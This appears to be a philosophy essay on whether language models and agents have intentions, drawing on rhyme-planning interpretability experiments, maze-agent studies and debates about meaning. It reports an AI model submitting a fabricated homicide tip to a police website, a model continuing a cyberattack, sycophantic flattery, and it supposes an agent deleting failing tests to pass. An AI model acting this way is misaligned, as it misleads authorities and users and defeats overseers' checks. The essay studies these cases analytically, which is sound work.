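The best-known candidate for a state that works like an intention comes from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing whatever made sense until it neared the end of the line and then finding a word that rhymed. Or it could have picked the last word first and written towards it. The researchers expected it to improvise.

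The researchers built an approximate copy of the model that is easier to interpret, so that they could trace what caused the word "rabbit". The copy contains 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or topic. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them, and they in turn made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

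Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "habit" much more often. The words before the ending changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", because the "rabbit" features had been promoting comparisons, which begin with phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". This intervention had an effect only at the line break.

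The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with the silver moon casting "its gentle light". Without intervention, the model's second line ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about moonlight on the path of a lone white rabbit.

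Nothing in Block's table played the role of a plan, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing one state changes both the last word of a line and the words that lead up to it. The line fits together because that state helped to shape all of it, much as Anna's intention to catch the 8:15 shapes what she does before she reaches the station.

But the evidence comes from favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned a word for which their copy of the model had no feature. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiment shows that one model sometimes selects candidate endings in advance, but not how common this is.

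### A simpler test on 23 models

Building an interpretable copy of a model takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a model whose internals are private. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a method that needs less computing power and applied it to 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

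They divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word or some property of it, such as its sound. In backward planning, it uses this representation to choose the words in between. A model that did only forward planning might represent the end of its line without choosing earlier words that lead to it.

For the rhyme experiments, they generated 105 first lines for each of ten groups of rhyming words, such as the words that rhyme with "light". They used 85 of the lines to measure how the model's internal state differs from one rhyme to another, and kept 20 for testing. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, for example, they calculated:

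steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

Averaging over many lines removes most of what is specific to each one, so the difference mainly reflects the rhyme. The researchers added this vector to the model's state at a single token near the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line normally. Each model wrote a second line 50 times for each test line, which produced 1,000 couplets for each change of rhyme.

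To test for forward planning, the researchers counted how often the second line ended with the new rhyme. In most models, this happened about as often as the model normally rhymed. The method worked much less well in the models that were worst at rhyming, such as the basic 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

To test for backward planning, they took a second line that the model had written, removed its last word, and gave the model the rest without the first line, so there was no longer a line to rhyme with. If the model still tended to supply a word with the right sound, the earlier words must have been leading towards one. All the models did this more often than chance, and steering them towards a new rhyme shifted the results towards that rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", for instance, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing".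 When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" makes "light" a natural ending even without the first line.

A further experiment used questions with one-word answers, such as "eye" or "heart". Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark made it write "an" less often and "a" more often, so its choice of article depended on a noun it had not yet written. The researchers found this effect in all 23 models and conclude that implicit planning, meaning planning in internal states rather than in written words, is a universal mechanism. This planning is generally weaker in smaller models.

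### Remembering a rhyme and choosing one

Suppose Anna is writing the second line of a couplet and can still see the first, which ends in "grab it". She might decide on "rabbit" and work towards it. Or she might look back at "grab it" before adding each word, favour words that could lead to some rhyme, and pick the last word only when she gets there. Either way, the line leads up to its ending, but only with the first method does she choose that ending in advance.

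Maar and colleagues could steer every model by intervening at the last word of the first line. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so the intervention may only have changed the model's representation of the first line. If someone altered Anna's memory so that she thought the first line ended in "light", she would write a different second line, whether or not she had planned its ending. Steering at the line break is a better test, since the model has already processed the first line by then. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

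In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's state at the line break. The probes did well on the largest models in three families, and did better than probes trained on states later in the line. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. They therefore took the line-break state from a couplet with a different rhyme and copied it into the couplet the model was completing. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect on the largest Qwen and Llama models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line, even though a probe could predict the rhyme from their state at the line break.

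The same caution applies to *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, which found that a model's state at the end of a question predicts features of its whole answer, including its length and confidence. A doctor can examine a patient's knees and predict how far she will walk, but the knees don't contain a plan for the walk. Prediction is evidence of a plan only if changing the state also changes the outcome in the right way.

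*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition that includes this. A model plans only if the same representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet the definition in simple cases. For example, they have features for "accountant" that cause them to write "an" instead of "a", and removing those features changes the article. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

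This conflicts with the claim that planning is universal only if both studies mean the same thing by planning. Together they suggest that nearly all models represent the sound their line must end with, and that this sound influences the words before the rhyme. Far fewer choose candidate words at the start of the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit". A candidate word that the model has not yet written, but that already shapes the line so that it leads to that word, is more like an intention, whereas a stored sound is closer to a memory.

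### Williams's five properties

The philosopher Iwan Williams compares such states with human intentions in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He doesn't define intention. Drawing largely on Bratman, he lists five properties that human intentions typically have, and allows that a state might have some of them without the rest:

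- Directive function: the state's job is to make the world match its content, as with the shopper's list.
- Distality: it can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- Abstraction: it can leave details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.
- Commitment: it settles on one of several incompatible options and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it leads to the choice of means and limits which other intentions the agent forms.

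He tests two kinds of representation. The first is what Lindsey and colleagues call output features, which promote a certain output, as the "rabbit" features do. The second is function vectors, which represent a task. If we give a language model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", it will usually answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found that these examples produce an internal state that helps cause the answer. When they inserted this state while a model was processing only the word "common", it answered "rare". Other function vectors make a model translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries.

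| Property | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Plausibly, in some models | Plausibly, in some models |
| Distality | Yes, over short stretches of text | Yes, over short stretches of text |
| Abstraction | Yes, to a degree | Yes, to a degree |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Not yet studied | Fairly strong evidence |

The evidence for planning comes from the couplet. A feature for words that rhyme with "it" activates the features for "rabbit" and "habit", much as having a goal leads a person to think of ways to reach it. The "rabbit" features then limit which words come before the ending. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Williams found evidence that a model represents content at least ten tokens ahead. That is much further than the next word, but not nearly as far ahead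 as a person's plan for next summer's holiday.

Whether the states have a directive function depends on what a function is. If a state's function is just what it does in the system, both kinds qualify, because they cause the model to produce certain outputs. On another account, function depends on history. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts helped our ancestors by pumping blood. In its first stage of training, a language model only predicts existing text, so the states that now guide its writing might be by-products of states that were useful for prediction. The case for states whose function is to guide writing is stronger if the model has also trained on text it generated. Butlin's theory, on which a system's goals also depend on its history of learning, treats the two kinds of training differently for a similar reason.

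It is also unclear how abstract function vectors are. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the vectors that models form for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found them almost unrelated. If Anna intends to find the opposite of a word, we would expect her intention to be the same whether or not she is given a list of answers. A function vector may represent something narrower, such as finding the opposite of a word in a multiple-choice question. The researchers also found other states, which they call concept vectors, that vary less with the format.

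### "Rabbit", "habit" and commitment

Williams thinks both kinds of state fall furthest short on commitment. At the line break, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence what the model writes. The model assigns a probability to each possible last word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Williams suggests that in ten runs, the model might write "rabbit" seven times and another word three times. Its states bias it towards certain words without settling on any of them, and in this respect they are more like Anna's competing desires to catch the train and to stay in bed.

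A random choice can still lead to an intention. Someone who finds two holidays equally attractive can toss a coin and then firmly intend to go on the one that wins. Lindsey and colleagues also generated the original couplet without randomness, by always taking the most likely token, and the features for both words were still active. The model seems to lack a state that forms once the choice has been made and excludes the alternative.

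Friedman and Duede doubt that this is so different from human planning. People often pursue one plan while keeping another available, and they carry out the first in a way that lets them switch to the second. Anna may intend to catch the 8:15 but buy a ticket that is also valid on the 8:40. The later train then influences what she does, even though she hasn't chosen it. The "habit" features might likewise represent a fallback.

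This is a good reason not to treat every influence from an alternative as a lack of commitment. But Anna will take her fallback, the 8:40, only if she misses the 8:15 or it doesn't run. As far as the experiments show, the "habit" features make "habit" more likely whether or not anything has gone wrong with "rabbit". To count as a fallback, they should have little effect on the ending while "rabbit" still fits, and more once it doesn't. Friedman and Duede would want to test this across many kinds of conversation, because they think examining one state in isolation can't tell us which mental state it resembles.

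Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in some surprising ways but differ in important ones, and doubts that a plain yes or no would tell us more. Goldstein and Levinstein are similarly cautious about whether these models have stable enough dispositions to act. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions* (abstract on PhilPeople), Williams and five colleagues go somewhat further. They consider the argument that AI models can't author artworks because they have no intentions. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship, and point to empirical evidence that all three may arise in at least some models.

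The two papers are compatible. Showing that lacking intentions is no obstacle to authorship requires only that some models may have the kinds of intention that authorship requires. A poet working towards a rhyme can keep two endings in mind until the last moment, and we would still call her the author of the line. So a state without the commitment Bratman describes might be enough for writing a poem but not for keeping an appointment.

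### From a planned word to an intended one

If Anna decides to end her line with "rabbit", she should look for another way to reach that word when something blocks her first one. Suppose a friend starts the line for her with "His hunger was a". Anna can no longer write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but she can write "His hunger was a match for any rabbit". We could test a language model in the same way by fixing the first few words of its line. If the model found a new way to reach "rabbit" when "habit" had become the easier ending, and stopped doing so when we suppressed the "rabbit" features, we would have evidence of something more than a bias.

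An intention should also give way to other intentions that it conflicts with. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" after a line ending in "light", the model wrote a line leading to "green" instead of one that rhymed. If "green" had popped into Anna's head while she was trying to rhyme with "light", she would have rejected it. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers forced the feature to be active, which may have overwhelmed a process that would normally have excluded an ending that doesn't rhyme. A better experiment would inject "green" at increasing strengths and check whether the features for the rhyme counteract it at low strengths.

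Another difference is that the model can't edit a plan it has already stored. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so nothing the model writes after the line break can alter its state there. Later tokens can draw on the "rabbit" features but not change them. To change the plan, the model would have to form a new state at a later token that overrides the old one. The plan could still be an intention, since people also make new decisions without erasing the memory of old ones. But we would need to find that later state, and in the original couplet the researchers found the planning features active only at the line break.

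Carrying out an intention usually involves tracking one's progress, and there is some evidence that models do this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2026, introduces a method for listing the words that an internal state disposes a model to write, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the answer. In a model disposed to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". The paper describes such words as signatures of the model's intentions. They are useful evidence of what a model is doing, but the method averages over many contexts to find words the model is ready to write if the occasion arises, which doesn't show that it has settled on writing them.

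Anscombe would also require the model to know what it is doing and be able to give its reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku did badly at this in the addition experiment. When researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the last digits and carrying the one, but it had not calculated the answer that way. If we asked it why it wrote "like a starving", it might correctly reply that it was leading up to "rabbit". But the answer would only count as the kind of knowledge Anscombe had in mind if it came from the state that shaped the line, and not from a plausible guess about why a poet might write those words. We could check by suppressing the "rabbit" features after the model had finished the line and asking it again.

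A model can also write its plan down before acting on it, which Maar and colleagues call explicit planning. If it writes "I'll end with 'rabbit'" and then composes the poem, the plan is part of the text, and the model can refer back to it hundreds of words later. The written plan also explicitly rules out "habit", which the features at the line break did not. But writing a plan does not commit the model to it, and the model may still write a different ending.

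## Language model agents given a goal: whose goal it is and how stable

A planned rhyme lasts for one line of verse, but a language model agent can pursue a goal through many steps. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools such as code editors, web browsers and file systems. Suppose Anna's office has a timetable program that lists the 8:15 to York as the 7:15 whenever the clocks have changed, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent writes a plan to reproduce the error, find its cause, change the code and run the program's tests. Its first fix corrects the 8:15 but puts the night trains on the wrong day, so a test fails. The agent reads the error message, undoes the fix and tries another, and it stops when every test passes.

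Goldstein and Levinstein call the performance of coding agents striking new evidence. An interpretationist can naturally say that this agent believes the fault is in the clock-change code, wants to do what Anna asked and intends to carry out its current plan. These attributions also help predict what it will do when a repair fails.

An inner-state theorist will look at the agent's written plan, but that plan may not control the agent the way a stored entry does in a BDI program. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report evidence that a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. So to find out whether the plan guides the agent, we have to edit it and see whether the agent acts differently.

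Functionalists may disagree about whether language agents have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that they do by the standard of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who required inner states that represent things and cause behaviour in the right way. But a psychofunctionalist, who takes the defining roles of mental states from the scientific study of human minds, may deny it because these agents are built so differently from humans.

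### An agent in a maze

It is hard to measure how well a coding agent pursues its goal because nobody knows the best possible sequence of edits, whereas a computer can work out the best move from every square of a maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore used mazes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a map of a square grid as text and told it to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. It could see the whole map at every step, so it did not have to explore or remember anything.

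The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two squares. The researchers made 10 grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, 300 in all, and ran the agent 10 times on each. The agent's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. They were optimal 100 per cent of the time on open floors and 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not just relying on familiar layouts.

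The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. We would expect this if it had sought the key as a means, just as Anna would stop looking for a taxi to the station if she learned that her train wasn't running. But 75 per cent of the agent's suboptimal moves went towards the useless key. On another grid, with two equally short routes, a useless key on one of them lowered the agent's success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

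An agent can make a wrong move while still pursuing its goal. Anna may run to the wrong platform because she has misread the board. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal state. The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its reconstruction of the walls was vague, but on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real map would have been optimal on the reconstructed one, so false beliefs about the grid may explain many of the agent's failures.

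That figure needs some caution because two of the four moves are often equally good on open ground, so some mistakes would fit the reconstructed map by chance. Of all moves, about 87 per cent were optimal on the real map and only 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one. The reconstruction did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as optimal.

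They also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its internal state. Their best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned in writing, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. From the state before this reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. However, sensible routes seldom double back, so a decoder could beat random guessing without finding a detailed plan.

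An interpretationist can already say that the agent intended to reach the goal square. For an inner-state theorist, finding where the model represents that square to be is not enough, because the model would also need to represent its location if told to avoid it. The decoded moves are closer to an intention, but the researchers have not shown that the states they decoded control behaviour. Altering one layer of the model at the tokens where the probes had read the map did not change its moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at either the tokens of the map itself or the token just before the move. In the rhyme experiment, by contrast, suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line.

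### A goal that came from someone else

Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications in attributing beliefs and desires to agents. One is that the user sets the goal, so the desires we attribute to the coding agent seem to derive from Anna's instructions.

An employee is in a similar position. Anna's manager tells her to attend a meeting in York. She wouldn't have gone otherwise, but once she has agreed, she intends to go. She plans the journey, turns down a lunch invitation and looks for another train if hers is cancelled. Neither Bratman nor an interpretationist requires her to have thought of the goal herself. Getting the goal from her manager also doesn't make it derived in Searle's sense, which concerns whether a state is about anything without an interpreter. Anna also left most decisions to the agent when she gave it her instruction. She didn't tell it to open the clock-change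 code, or to undo the first repair when the night trains went wrong.

An instruction predicts what a system will do only if the system adopts it. This is a problem for the objection that we can predict the agent from the instruction alone, without attributing a goal to it. Suppose the agent comes across a comment in the code telling the reader to delete all the timetables, and carries on with the repair. To explain why it acted on only one of the two instructions it read, we have to say something about the agent as well as the words it was given.

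The agent compares less well with an employee when we ask why each accepted the goal. Anna agreed to go to York because she wants to keep her job, and other things she cares about would make her refuse to forge an invoice. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin distinguishes pursuing goals from having desires. For Butlin, a system with desires uses its goals in practical reasoning and has acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language model agents don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent wants a correct timetable in the way that Anna wants to keep her job. It is a much weaker reason to deny that the agent intends to repair the program, since people often intend to do things they don't want for their own sake.

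### Memory between sessions

Goldstein and Levinstein also say that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they don't build up stable beliefs over time. That is no longer true of agents in general. Millière and Buckner mention agents with added memory modules, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists memory among the extensions that turn a language model into an agent. A coding agent with a memory could record that two tests still fail and start its next session from there.

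Only a stored note survives overnight in this example, and the model reads it as it reads everything else. According to the textbook, there is little evidence on how memory and other extensions affect agents' cognitive status. We could begin by checking whether the agent treats its own notes differently from Anna's instructions. If Anna finds a better route to the station, she can change her plan without asking anyone, but she would check with her manager before skipping the meeting. If the agent treated "restore the old version first" as equally binding whoever wrote it, it would not be treating the note as its own plan.

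An intention only needs to last as long as the task. If Anna lost her memory on Tuesday evening, it would still be true that she had intended to catch the 8:15 that morning.

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that we have a belief only if we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's parameters don't change after training, so it may seem unable to revise anything within a single session, and therefore to lack beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from the text in their context. When the failed test shows that the first repair was wrong, the coding agent stops relying on that repair, although its parameters have not changed.

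### Competing dispositions and changes of wording

An agent may also lack a single, consistent set of dispositions. Its training on existing text, its later fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape what it does, with no clear ranking among them. The useless key in the maze may be a small example, if an association from training was competing with the task.

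Anna's dispositions also come from many places, including her upbringing and her manager. Bratman cares about how she deals with conflicts between them. Once she has settled on the 8:15, she no longer weighs it against staying in bed. Suppose the coding agent could make the last test pass by deleting it. If the agent sometimes does this and sometimes repairs the code, depending on details that have nothing to do with the timetable, we can't predict it well by saying either that it intends to repair the program or that it intends to make the tests pass.

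Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Slightly rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as using many different means to reach one goal. But not all variation counts against an intention. If Anna asks the agent to "fix" the timetable on Monday and to "correct" it on Tuesday, it may edit different files but get the trains right both times, so only its means have changed. The objection applies if one wording leads the agent to repair the timetable and the other leads it to delete a test.

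A changed plan can be hard to tell from an unstable one. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which an early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the other role. It may have learned something about how the other player decides and adjusted its strategy, or the earlier text may just have influenced its next answer.

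### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who has drawn attention to this instability, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. These models train on text written by people with many different aims. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) reports the argument that a model predicting the next word can sometimes infer part of what the writer believed, wanted and intended. A request for help with code might then lead the model to continue as a helpful programmer would, and different wording might produce a different character. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan still thinks it perfectly natural to speak loosely of what such a system believes.

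On this view, the model plays a programmer who intends to repair the timetable, just as Hamlet intends to avenge his father. The model itself no more intends the repair than the actor playing Hamlet intends to kill anyone. But the actor only pretends to stab people, whereas the coding agent really changes the code. The actor also has intentions of his own, which would be obvious if the theatre caught fire and he ran for the exit. To show that a model is only playing a part, we would have to find aims that it keeps across parts and that explain why it takes each one on. Those aims might then be the model's own intentions. If we found none, there would be no performer whose aims differ from the character's.

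Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the objection from instability, each suited to one of these possibilities. The first is that every session produces a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, the chess player has the goal of beating you and no interest in poetry. This explains why aims differ between sessions, but not why an aim might shift during one. It also complicates memory, since an agent that resumed yesterday's repair would be more like a colleague taking over at the end of a shift.

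The other reply is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety. A model could then tell different people different things without changing its mind, and its inconsistency would be evidence of lying. Stone and Stojnić (2026) provide some support for this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, citing research showing that many chatbots give more favourable feedback on work in which the user is invested, and often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. But the aim of pleasing the user is vague enough to fit almost any answer after the fact, like the lectern's desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world. To be useful, it should rule some behaviour out. For example, if Anna would be equally pleased with the same repair however she worded her request, rewording it should not lead the model to delete a test.

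Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether language models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. They expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model, but its behaviour provides much more limited evidence than a person's does.

### Whether the agent means what it writes

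When the coding agent writes "I'll check the clock-change code next", it seems to be announcing an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it isn't saying anything at all:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of the right kind.
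3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" means. They extend this to all words, since any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Sita need not think consciously about meaning, as long as her concept of the animal, and not of the sports equipment, explains why she used the word.

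They give several reasons for the second premise. The token for "bat" has the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. The model also chooses its words partly at random. The other words Sita could have chosen would all have expressed the same belief, whereas the tokens a program picks from need not share a meaning.

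The point about numbering leaves out what the model does next. Attention adjusts the model's state for each token to fit the context, so the model can be in one state when it processes "bat" in a passage about caves and in another when the passage is about cricket. If these states also explain what it writes next, they are quite like the concepts that explain what Sita says. The argument from training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what it does. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but Anna doesn't intend to leave descendants when she runs for a train. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument when they say that the same lists of numbers could stand for many different things, because their opponents must then explain what makes a model's state about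 bats.

Stone and Stojnić think the first premise is mistaken. They imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that "she" should have her medication in two hours. The doctor means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The words meant something other than what the doctor had in mind, so meaning doesn't depend on the speaker's intention in the way the first premise requires.

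If they are right, Anna can rely on the coding agent's note about the clock-change code, or complain that it is false, whether or not the agent intended to tell her anything. Conversely, an agent whose words were meaningless might still intend to repair a program, just as a dog can intend to dig up a bone without meaning anything by its barks.

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots' words have meaning, but they doubt that chatbots have intentions. Developers train chatbots to choose the text that scores best, and Stone and Stojnić see no clear sign that such choices involve the commitment Bratman describes. But an agent might learn to stick to a plan because doing so earns better scores. An agent that reconsidered everything after each edit would probably do badly on a long repair.

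### Starting from the fact that it answers

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) defends the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. It starts from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers our questions. As Millière and Buckner summarise the rest of the argument, we are good at recognising answers when people give them, and we should trust the same ability with chatbots. Nobody can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make answering a coherent thing to do. So our justification for saying that ChatGPT answered also justifies attributing those beliefs and intentions to it. By the same reasoning, if Anna can see that the agent repaired the timetable at her request, she is entitled to say that it intended to.

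They also criticise two popular arguments against this view. The first is that a language model is just autocomplete. Predicting text doesn't make a model just a text predictor, any more than playing basketball makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might say that text prediction explains everything a model does, but this either admits that the model understands and answers questions or assumes that it doesn't. The second argument is that a model's odd mistakes show it has no mind. Small children also make things up and walk away in the middle of conversations, yet they have plans and desires. Similarly, an agent that drifts towards a useless key may still intend to reach the goal.

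Both criticisms are fair, but they only remove reasons for scepticism. The positive case depends on what we observe when a chatbot "answers". We also say that a departure board told us the platform, and we don't conclude that it intended to. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that a chatbot answers. Yet people typing to Block's machine would say just as sincerely that it answered them. Anyone who denies that a look-up table has intentions will therefore want more evidence than an ordinary conversation.

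### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes a position in between. He adopts an interpretationist approach to be as generous to the models as possible. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It also gave suitable answers when he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town a fan should visit to see where he was married. Frankish argues that we could predict these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and that by this standard it has millions of beliefs.

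Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires. On his version of the intentional stance, we attribute the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs, and a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone. But without any desires it would have no reason to say anything, so he attributes one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. In his view, ChatGPT acts intentionally when it makes a move in this game, just as a chess computer does when it moves a knight, but it never warns or advises anyone.

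Frankish's argument has different results for a coding agent. He considers why we shouldn't say that people, too, are only playing the chat game, and answers that what people say is connected with a great deal else that they do. The same is true of what the coding agent writes. After writing that it will undo the first repair, it does so and runs the tests again. Dennett's original procedure also starts from a system's purpose, and a coding agent has a purpose even if it has no needs.

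Frankish could reply that the agent is playing a longer game, in which editing files is a kind of move. But he allows a system to have further desires that serve its basic one, so a system with a single ultimate aim can still have many intentions. If the agent wants to play, and playing well requires a correct timetable, it also wants a correct timetable, much as Anna wants to get to York because she wants to keep her job.

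### What each side would accept as evidence

Suppose researchers give the coding agent the timetable task in 200 different wordings, and it repairs the program every time, in several ways, without ever deleting a test. Goldstein and Levinstein call for research into this kind of stability. For this one task, the result would answer the objection they take most seriously.

Frankish attributes to a system only what he needs to predict its behavior, so he would want to know whether adding an aim of repairing the timetable to the desire to play the game helps predict what the agent will do. A colleague could test this by correcting the program while the agent was halfway through. An agent that aimed at a correct timetable should notice that the tests now pass and stop, while one that was only producing the sort of thing programmers produce might go on making plausible edits.

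Cappelen and Dever think ordinary observation already gives us enough evidence, and they argue that looking for mechanisms inside a model can't help us discover its mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to look inside the model, because their account of Sita implies that they should change their minds if researchers found a state that stood for the timetable itself, not just for the tokens describing it, and showed that this state explained what the agent wrote.

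A representationalist would also require a state that represents the corrected timetable as something to bring about. Changing that state's content from the York trains to the Leeds trains should redirect the whole repair, as changing a BDI robot's stored goal redirects its journey.

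## A false tip to the police: intention in law and everyday judgement

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model developed by Anthropic, submitted a false tip through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, saying that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had given the model the task of generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic in October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been treated as spam and had never reached them.

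Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more of the company's account. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and added a street name from the page. The site contained no description of the killer. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

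Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. "Unintended" here means that the company did not intend the action. If Anna sends a trainee to post her letters and he opens one, she did not intend him to open it, but he may well have intended to. Calling the model's action unintended likewise leaves open whether the model intended anything.

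### What the model might have intended

If a person had written the tip, we would call it a lie. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) uses the verb "fabricates", which can mean either making something up or making it up to deceive. The difference matters because, like Anscombe's man at the pump, the model may have acted intentionally under some descriptions and not others. It could have intended to complete an example task and submit the form without intending to write something false or to make detectives believe in a witness who did not exist.

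To find out, we would need to know:

- whether the model represented the site as a real police site or only as a page to practise on;
- whether it represented its statement as false, or just produced the kind of sentence that belongs in such a box;
- whether the likely effect on the police made any difference to what it did;
- whether it had settled on sending a tip before it wrote one.

We could investigate the third point by giving the model the same task on a bakery's website with a form for customers' memories. If it invented a visit to the bakery just as readily, we would not need a wish to mislead detectives to explain the tip. The causal definition of intention suggests also testing whether the model would still send the tip if the police already believed there was a witness.

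Researchers can run tests of this kind. When Anthropic studied a separate set of cybersecurity incidents, it edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that its situation was real, but the model still went on the attack.

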